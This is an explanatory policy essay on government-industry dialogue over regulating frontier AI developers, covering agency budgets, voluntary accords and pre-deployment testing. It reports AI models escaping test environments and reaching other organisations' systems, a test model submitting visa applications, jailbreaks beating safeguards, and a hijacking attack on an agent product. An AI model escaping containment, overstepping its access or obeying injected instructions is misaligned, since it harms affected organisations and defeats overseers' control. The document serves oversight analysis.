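# Government and industry dialogue on regulating frontier AI developers

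## Why companies build frontier AI and governments mainly write rules

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of the day, so a frontier model from 2023 would no longer count as one. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A company gradually adjusts these weights while running text, code and other data through many thousands of specialised chips. The finished model can write software, answer questions about law or chemistry, and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

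The main frontier developers, or companies that train frontier models, in the United States are OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind), Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). China has Alibaba, DeepSeek and several others. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counted 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. France, Canada and the United Kingdom had one each.

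Governments worry about frontier models for reasons that rarely apply to ordinary software. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager (2023), defines a frontier model as one whose abilities could severely threaten public safety, for instance by designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software or evading human control. It summarises a white paper, some of whose co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the case for regulating these models as a separate class came partly from inside the companies that build them.

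A government's regulatory tools are its means of steering a company: laws, licences, information demands, inspections, fines, export controls, purchasing and court orders. Company capabilities are what a developer can build, observe and do with its staff, computing power, money and models, as distinct from what a model itself can do, such as finding software flaws. State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, which depends on its staff, expertise, equipment and budget. A government with many tools but little capacity has to ask the company for information. Economists call this information asymmetry, where one side knows things that the other needs for its decisions.

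Proposals for dealing with the asymmetry fall into four broad groups. The first relies mainly on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges a company to make or keep. The second is co-regulation, in which the law sets duties and industry helps write the detailed rules for meeting them. The third would have government license and supervise private bodies that check or certify developers. The fourth is direct state control. All four require officials and companies to talk to each other, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, where industry steers regulation to serve its own interests rather than the public's.

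### One model, from training to later use

Before a developer in California starts training a new flagship model, its staff know how many chips they have reserved, what data they will use, how they plan to protect the weights from theft and roughly what the run will cost. The cloud company that owns the data centre knows how much power the chips draw. Officials know only what they read in the press, unless a law requires the developer to tell them more. The run then takes months; leading models have trained for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI.

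Before a model is trained, not even its developer can reliably predict which abilities it will have. Anderljung and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly seen abilities appear or improve suddenly. A regulator who wanted to act on dangerous abilities would therefore have nothing to measure yet. Many proposals start from computing power because it can be measured in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sorts the available tools by stage, beginning with a duty to notify the government before any training run above a threshold. The threshold under discussion at the time was 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, meaning 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, about five times what OpenAI's GPT-4 had needed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used this figure, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act, the European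 Union's main law on AI, also ties extra duties to training compute.

Notification rules could become stricter. Belfield describes a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators have to submit. Later, a regulator might have to approve the run. Security rules also belong at this stage, since a thief who copies the weights gets the whole model. In September 2024, Belfield reported that no company had reached the third of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND. At that level, a developer could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

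Auditors could check data centres for undeclared training runs. One method is to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with a hidden training run fails to answer in time, so the auditor learns that it is busy but not what it is computing. Such checks would work only where a government can enter the data centre or pressure its owner.

Once the model works, the company's employees start using it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. This is called internal deployment, and it often happens before or without public release. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a data page from a research group that tracks the industry, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. The developer holds the logs of this activity, and no customer or outside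 researcher sees it. A government could demand reports, send inspectors or protect employees who speak up, though existing law covers this stage less than any other.

Before releasing a model to the public, the developer runs its own evaluations and may let a government body run others. This is called pre-deployment testing. Two civilian bodies do most of the government testing. In the United States, it is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that by October 2026 had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In Britain, it is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, offered recruits "pre-release access to multiple frontier models" and named its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview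 as an example of the team's work. That team builds imitation computer networks and has models attack them.

Testing a model well takes a lot of work. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, a model's results depend heavily on scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Testers have to try many arrangements to find the one that gets the model's best performance. Then they read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, brute-forced the answer or failed because the question was faulty.

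Testing models for weapons risks is one area where the government has knowledge that the developer lacks. Its weapons experts and intelligence services hold classified information on what an attacker would need, and a tester with that information can judge whether a model's chemistry answers are dangerous or only sound alarming. A government could get access to models for these tests through an agreement with the developer, a purchasing contract, or a legal requirement.

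At release, the developer decides who gets the model and how much to tell them. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, developers offered 45 through an API, a connection that lets customers use the model while the weights stay on the company's machines. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. Several leading developers also no longer disclose model size, the amount of training data or the length of training. Belfield's tool for this stage is the release gate, where the regulator reviews independent test results and decides whether the model may go out, needs more safeguards or has to wait. Governments have other ways to hold up a release, including court orders and, as the United States showed in 2026, export controls on the model itself. When companies need approval in practice although no law requires it, this is called de facto licensing.

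The 2026 releases of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 illustrate how unprepared a government can be. IFP describes both models as a marked jump in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks without human help. The White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an improvised meeting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose job is to defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

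In later use, banks, hospitals and individual users learn what the model does for them, and police and courts see some of the harm. The developer can read its logs, but a request for help with network security looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. Outsiders also find new uses, and Anderljung and colleagues recommend fresh risk assessments whenever significant new information turns up. General law applies throughout this stage, including to fraud committed with a model. If the developer has published the weights, though, nobody can recall them. Even strict control of closed models limits access to similar capabilities only for a time, since by Epoch AI's measure the best open-weight model in October 2026 had about the same cyber ability as closed models six to seven months earlier.

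Over this life cycle, a government learns more about a model but loses leverage over it. The government could prevent the most harm before and during training, when it knows least. By the time officials can see the model's effects, millions of people may be using it.

### Why the capability gathered in companies

*Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (Kim, 2026) compares AI with the internet, which began in 1969 as a US Defense Department project. Federal agencies defined its protocols and universities built it with public money, so when private firms rushed in during the 1990s, they built on a publicly designed system. With AI, companies could see the commercial prospects early, and they already had the data and programmers, and later the chips. Kim concludes that public institutions had little chance to shape AI's foundations.

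Hardware ownership fits that account only in part. In 2019 companies owned 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI points out that governments and academic laboratories ran many of the leading machines, such as Summit in the United States. By 2025 the private share was 80 percent. Governments kept building, and the capacity of public clusters grew 1.8 times a year, or roughly 34-fold over six years, but private clusters grew 2.7 times a year. So the public sector had a strong position in hardware when the race began, used it mostly for other things, and then fell behind companies that were spending to serve a market.

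Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 percent, and academia produced one on its own, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI picks these models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation, so the list does not cover every model. But it is probably a fair guide to who builds important models, and only a very different selection would reverse industry's 87-to-1 lead over academia.

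Within industry, a few developers use a large part of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025, measured in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median estimate) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
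| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, roughly a third of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world. These five developers therefore account for a minority of AI computing power, as Epoch AI also found in a separate analysis in May 2026. However, OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

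Few organisations build frontier AI because it is so expensive. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought the computing for a frontier model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's projections, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure came close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. The largest cloud companies, which back the developers, were on course for $770 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

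*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends hold, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. The projection could fail for several reasons, most obviously a shortage of power. Most governments could not afford that sum in any case. The United States could, since its defence budget is around $831 billion a year, so its lack of a public frontier model is a political choice.

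Pay is a smaller expense but possibly a harder problem for governments to fix. The standard US federal pay scale topped out at $195,200 in Washington in 2025, and IFP says CAISI would have to exceed that cap to compete with industry for senior researchers. UK AISI gets around the ordinary civil-service scale with a "technical allowance", which makes up nearly half of the salary at the top of its range. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Neither government can offer shares in a fast-growing company, as developers can. Researchers clearly care about more than money, though. UK AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, a chief technology officer who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and research leaders who have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

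AI companies also move faster than governments. OpenAI released 19 of the notable models of 2025, about one every 19 days. Lawmakers can propose rules quickly, and members of the US Congress introduced more than 150 bills on AI in the two-year session that ended in January 2025, but turning a proposal into a working rule takes time. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how court challenges and layers of required procedure have made American agencies reluctant to write or update formal rules at all, which legal scholars call ossification. Agencies fall back on guidance documents and informal pressure, which are faster but much harder for the public to follow. Much of what is called dialogue between governments and developers is guidance or pressure of this kind, used in place of formal rules.

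Public budgets are also slow compared with AI development. In June 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, was already preparing its request for the fiscal year that begins in October 2027. If OpenAI kept up its 2025 pace, it would release about two dozen notable models before that money arrived.

### Three agencies and one developer

CAISI is the smallest of the public bodies that matter here, relative to the country it serves. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money, reports that Congress appropriated $1.85 billion for NIST in the previous round, including $55 million for AI, of which $10 million was for CAISI. The same budget included $663 million for local and outside projects that individual members of Congress had requested, according to official figures that Gates and Szakal (2026)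 presented to NIST's advisers in *NIST Budget Update*. A loan from a federal technology fund brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million a year.

IFP estimated the cost of each task that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI. Doing all of them would cost at least $84 million a year. For $26 million, CAISI could run basic evaluations for the gravest risks and set simple standards, with little left for working with industry or other governments. The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal year 2027, which is close to the smaller estimate. It drew up that request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. IFP wants CAISI to grow, and its estimate relies on interviews with people at evaluation organisations, who may well want the same. But even half of the $84 million estimate would exceed the requested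 budget.

At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, CAISI's yearly budget of $15 million would pay for a little over three hours of the company's computing and infrastructure. The $84 million version would pay for about nineteen hours. A testing body does not need to match a developer's spending, but it does need enough people and chips to run its own tests on every important model in the short time before release, and $15 million is a small budget for that work.

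CAISI has had leadership and staffing problems as well as money problems. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job (Collins, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where an official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" body that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, added that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

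In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise funding, though Congress appropriates money in a separate step (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Other parts of the government have been shrinking. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025 and faced a proposed cut of another $707 million.

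Britain spends a larger share of its government budget on UK AISI than the United States spends on CAISI. IFP calculates that CAISI would have $850 million a year if the United States matched Britain's share. UK AISI calls itself the largest and best-funded team in the world devoted to the risks of advanced AI. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025 by the Commission's own count, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants. It is the only one of the three with the legal power to demand documents from a developer and to fine it, though Britain has the greater technical strength. The United States has most of the leading developers within its jurisdiction but the weakest specialist body.

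### Authority here, capability there

*Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a policy brief that the NYU Center on International Cooperation contributed to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, argues that technological capability and the authority to govern belong to different actors, with no stable institution connecting them. Developers privately make the decisions that shape risks, and governments make rules about the results. In the brief's words, "authority defines rules, but capability determines outcomes". The brief deliberately covers only the diagnosis and leaves remedies to a second paper.

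According to the brief, existing arrangements rest on three false premises, one of which is that governments can engage with a single "private sector". In practice, companies' businesses and interests differ. Google owns its chips, while OpenAI rents them. SpaceX rents out computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its direct competitors in AI. Nvidia sells to nearly everyone. A developer that gives away its weights has little to gain from release rules that a developer with an API could easily accept. An official who invites "industry" to a meeting therefore hears only the interests of the companies that attend.

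Another premise, that regulators can see what they regulate, mostly fails for frontier AI, as the life of a single model shows, and disclosure has been getting worse. Kim argues that the developers do not fully understand their systems either; they enlarge a model, watch what emerges and adjust. A government with all of a developer's data would therefore still share the developer's uncertainty.

The brief objects to the last premise, that the existing channels for taking part are transparent enough for oversight. In August 2026, for example, the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released the text. Citizens, smaller companies and other governments could not tell what the developers had agreed to.

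The three criticisms are convincing, but the larger claim that capability determines outcomes is harder to accept as it stands, because governments keep powers that no developer has. Courts are the oldest of these. Dickinson argues that the general law of contract, fraud, defamation and injury already covers most of what AI can do wrong, and that special statutes tend to go out of date and favour large incumbents. Judges do not need to forecast the technology, because the parties bring the evidence. But courts normally act only after someone has suffered harm and can prove it, and Belfield argues for earlier checks because some harms would be too severe to wait for.

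Governments can exert control much earlier through chips. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear export rules cover. One firm in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A government that controls a step in that chain can decide who gets to train a frontier model, and Belfield proposes using that power to make access to large numbers of chips conditional on accepting oversight. Few governments control such a step, but any government can set conditions on what it buys and what crosses its border. Companies take part in international rule-making only where states admit them.

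Kim cites genetically modified crops as a precedent. In the 1990s governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks and who had to prove safety. They did not try to outpace the biotechnology firms, and the industry grew within those limits. The comparison somewhat overstates how easily governments can control AI, because seeds have to pass through ports and fields while models reach users over the internet. But it shows that a state can set the terms for a technology it cannot make itself.

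Governments have tools to regulate AI but leave many of them unused. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* agrees with the NYU brief that power has moved into private hands, but adds a reason unrelated to expertise, which is that most states are wary of regulating too hard in case innovation goes elsewhere. American spending on CAISI seems to reflect this wariness more than incapacity, since the government could properly equip that testing body for about the price of one F-35 fighter and has not. The NYU brief is therefore strongest on what governments don't know. They can change outcomes in AI drastically, but they mostly lack the information to do so precisely, and they have to deal with the developers to get it.

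### What dialogue can transfer to the state

Consultation is the simplest form. Officials publish a plan or call a meeting, and companies respond. The UN's Global Dialogue, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, is the largest consultation so far. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states with companies, academics and civil society. A regulator can learn from consultation where a draft rule would be unworkable and what each company wants, but it does not learn what companies prefer to keep quiet, and it gains no technical skill.

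Joint drafting goes further, because the company's experts help write the text or build the instrument. The EU has worked this way on its code of practice for general-purpose models. In the United States, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark called DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISI. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An agency that takes part in such work can reuse the result on the next model. But it also adopts its partner's choices about what to measure and where to set thresholds, and an agency that could not have built the test alone will have trouble noticing if those choices favor the partner. This is probably the form of dialogue most open to capture, because the influence lies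 in technical details that few outsiders read.

Companies also make promises, for instance to test models for certain dangers or to withhold a model that fails. Officials and journalists can judge a company's conduct against a published promise, but the promise gives the state no right to enforce it, and the company can usually rewrite it.

Information sharing ranges from private briefings to public reports. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, has a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Companies can publish reports on how they follow it through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which analyses the answers together. Brookings counts 57 countries in the group that supports the scheme. Because the reports share a format, a small ministry can compare developers that would never have briefed it. Each company still chooses what to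 report, and readers cannot independently check it. Private briefings can in principle go deeper, but IFP found that those in Washington were infrequent and "high-level and sanitized", largely because the government had too few experts to ask probing follow-up questions.

Joint testing gives a government the most. When UK AISI's staff test an unreleased model, they produce their own results and get better at testing other developers' models. The cooperation can extend to research. According to the British government's announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, both companies help fund UK AISI's Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as intended. The money is welcome but a little awkward, because UK AISI tests models from one of the donors. Access also depends on the developer's consent, which can lapse when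 a test matters most. Testers who find something alarming can warn the company and the minister, but neither UK AISI nor CAISI has any legal power of its own to delay the release.

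## The case for voluntary cooperation

A testing body can start work as soon as a developer grants access, while waiting for a statute might take years. This speed is the main argument for working with companies before legislating, or instead of it. Even supporters who don't consider companies especially trustworthy can argue that officials who legislate today would write bad rules, and that cooperation reduces some of the danger while officials learn.

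The first argument for voluntary cooperation is that developers know more than legislators about testing their models. If Congress wanted to require developers to keep models from breaking out of their test environments, it would have to decide what counts as a test environment, which actions a company must log and how quickly someone must look at an alert. The engineers who run such tests know which of these requirements would catch a real escape and which would only produce paperwork. President Trump made a cruder version of this argument in September 2026, when he told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

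Companies know more, which is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't settle whether the law should also bind them. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) begins with much the same premise. It advises governments to build on the testing standards and practices already emerging in industry, and to bring in that expertise from the start, but it concludes that government testing of the most advanced models should be mandatory before release.

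A stronger argument for waiting is that rules go out of date. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in a December 2024 report by the House's AI task force. Johnson also called consensus in Congress "elusive", so technological change was not the only obstacle to legislation. But a statute based on that report would probably have needed amending within two years, which would again have required majorities in Congress.

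Voluntary terms can change much faster than laws. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed that models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. By 29 September, less than eight weeks after the news of Meta's incident, six companies had signed a document with a clause on this problem, a pace few legislatures could match. A law could set a general duty and let an agency update the details, but American agencies are slow to revise formal rules, as Dickinson's account of ossification shows. But companies can loosen voluntary standards just as quickly as they tighten them.

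### Speed and competition with China

The Trump administration's main reason for avoiding heavy rules is competition with China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the country to innovate faster than its competitors and "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). At the White House on 29 September 2026, Trump described AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place", and promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A week earlier, he had rejected "globalist" control of AI (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*).

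Vice President JD Vance shares the concern about China but is also suspicious of the companies. In mid-September he told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier developers begging the government to regulate them, and compared their requests to a "Trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) notes that he neither named a company nor explained what he thought the companies stood to gain. The usual worry about such requests is that large firms can afford compliance costs that would put smaller rivals out of business. Vance did not rule out regulation, but he wanted to "regulate smartly" and stay ahead of China, and he thought Congress and the White House should agree on the approach. The Times of Oman summarised another of his criticisms of developers in its headline, *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*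 (2026). By the end of the month he was publicly praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

If a developer's motives are suspect when it asks for a law, they should be at least as suspect when it writes its own safety standards. Vance could reply that a self-written standard binds only the companies that sign it, while a bad law would also burden start-ups that had no part in drafting it. That is a fair point about competition, but it doesn't address public concerns about safety.

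The argument from China depends on four claims: American developers are ahead, rules would slow them down, Chinese developers would keep going at full speed, and the lost time would matter for security or prosperity. The first is a fairly safe assumption. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail closed models in cyber ability by six to seven months. Since Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, that gap gives a rough idea of how small the American lead might be. A government review that stopped all work at a company for a month would use up about 15 percent of a lead that size.

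But a review before release would not normally stop all work. While officials tested a model, its developer could keep using it internally and training the next one. The company would lose revenue, and its customers would wait a month longer for a better model. Those losses are real but much smaller than the loss of a month of research. Requiring approval before training would cause a larger loss. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against some rules than others, a distinction Trump does not make in his general statements.

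Trump also said on 29 September that the United States was "leading by a lot". If so, the country has time for a few weeks of testing, and the argument for haste is weaker. A voluntary audit as thorough as a compulsory one would use the same engineers and cause much the same delay. Voluntary cooperation can therefore protect the lead only if it is laxer than regulation or if it lets companies skip checks that achieve nothing. Its supporters need the second to be true, but nobody can yet show that it is.

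### The White House Accord

The administration put its preference in writing on 29 September 2026, when Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (SpaceXAI) and Nvidia, which, unlike the others, mainly sells chips. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the title means AI in general, not a machine that surpasses humans. Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term the same day, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an era. Some accounts use the accord's other name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

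Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a one-page pact with the signatures on a further page. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" set up four layers of controls and audits, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Lawyers usually read "should" as a recommendation, and "shall" or "must" as a duty. The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed on some in December. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them from a White House statement.

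| Layer | What it is for | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
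| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and includes the clause on hacking, under which companies should make sure their models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways. To see how the layers would fit together, suppose a model under test finds an open internet connection and logs in to a hospital's server. The company's monitoring should raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team should find the gap in the monitoring, and if that team is careless or under pressure to ship, the outside auditor may still notice it. The board committee then hears about the failure from people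 who do not all report to the same manager, and can press the chief executive to fix it.

This is a sensible design. Banks organise their risk management in a similar way, with separate teams to take risks, check them and audit the checks. But a public supervisor can read a bank's internal reports and order changes, while under the accord the reports go no further than the board. None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditors find or to tell the hospital. The auditors' independence from the companies that pay them is also a problem, and it matters most to those who want government to license the auditors.

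The accord also carries no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirement, and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he saw among developers. But its text leaves room for lawmakers and regulators to turn the four steps into binding rules later. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share best practice, so the companies will write much of the accord's substance later.

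The administration has sounded more satisfied with the accord than some of the companies. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, called it only "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who has kept his distance from calls for a slowdown, also called it a start. In an earlier version of *Read the deal* (Rugaber et al., 2026), he emphasised the several layers of checking and said that the companies' boards would "independently review" the auditors' reports.

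The accord has some support outside the government and the companies from people who would distrust a new regulator. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a self-regulatory standard and "in many ways a positive step", though he thinks it leaves other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was uneasy about putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents.

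In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. One developer might ask its external auditor to examine every internal use of a model, while another might ask its external auditor only to check that certain documents exist. The regular meetings could narrow such differences, but a standard that all six companies must accept is likely to be close to the most that the least willing company will accept.

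It is also unclear how much the accord changes. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously committed to them. The board committee and the common timetable are probably the most useful additions, because they give journalists and shareholders something specific to ask about.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The resulting body is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the administration sees frontier AI mainly as a national security issue.

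The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day window, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. According to *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael, who is also a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

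Michael's reporting system may matter more than the accord. The accord moves information up inside each company, whereas incident reports would bring some of it to the government. If OpenAI told officials how a model had escaped, the officials could warn other developers to look for the same flaw. No company could easily do this alone without embarrassing itself in front of competitors. An Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications gave the Force an early case to practise on.

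That week its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", but the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. A developer that reported late would face the task force's anger and any action the government could take under existing laws.

The December deadlines came out of a later meeting between the Force and the six companies. They address one complaint about the accord, that a company could postpone everything indefinitely without breaking it. The first deadlines fall three months after the signing, which is the kind of speed that supporters of cooperation promise. But the deadlines are easy to meet. By 31 December a company has to form a team, sign a contract with an auditor and announce a roadmap. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the companies only "aim" to hold their board meetings by the end of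 January, so a company could comply with every date and still not have a single audited control. As of early December none of the dates had arrived, so the signatories have no record to judge yet.

### The testing agreements

Pre-deployment testing has a longer record. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The institute was to study how to measure the models' abilities and risks, and to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The State of Brand, a website critical of the administration's reluctance to regulate, put the total in 2026 at more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, with all five major American frontier developers taking part voluntarily. The executive order of June 2026 kept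 access voluntary.

In an early example of this work, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024, before its release. They measured its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards. Publicly available jailbreaks defeated the built-in safeguards in most of the American institute's attempts. The institutes published their results in November, about four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

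The developer receives the findings of such tests and decides what to do about them. The public may not see the findings. CAISI no longer publishes its research, so outsiders learn less about American testing now than when there were only two agreements.

The clearest case of government testing that led to a fix involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in it. The staff combined these with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker feeds the agent instructions that it follows as if they were legitimate. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the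 flaws within one business day.

OpenAI could hardly have repaired the flaws faster if a law had required it. CAISI had no power to order the repair and did not need it, because its testers had found problems that OpenAI's own staff had missed and that OpenAI wanted to know about. The case shows that a government body can add skill as well as scrutiny. It was an easy case, though, because the repair took little effort, did not delay a flagship model, and protected OpenAI's own customers. A harder test would be a finding that required months of extra work just as a rival was about to release a better model.

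### What holds a company in

The main objection to voluntary cooperation concerns that situation. A company can stop cooperating when cooperation hurts its business, and it hurts most when the danger is most serious. Press Herald's *Take no comfort in Big Tech's commitment to responsible AI* (2023) argued, about an earlier round of White House pledges, that if keeping a commitment would put a company at a competitive disadvantage, ignoring it or interpreting it laxly could be "a matter of life and death" for the business. A company can also withdraw gradually, for example by handing over a model two days before release instead of three weeks, or by giving its auditor a narrower brief.

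Signing together helps a little, because a company that audits its models carefully is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have promised to do the same. Nvidia's Jensen Huang described the developers at the White House as "moving together as one". But each company has to believe that the others are keeping the promise, and it has little reason to when the audits are unpublished. The six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

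Supporters reply that companies have a lot to lose by leaving. A company will stay as long as complying costs less than the penalty for leaving, multiplied by the chance that someone notices. The penalty may be large, because developers sell to banks and hospitals, which need to trust them, and depend on investors who follow the news. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was "pacing our progress".

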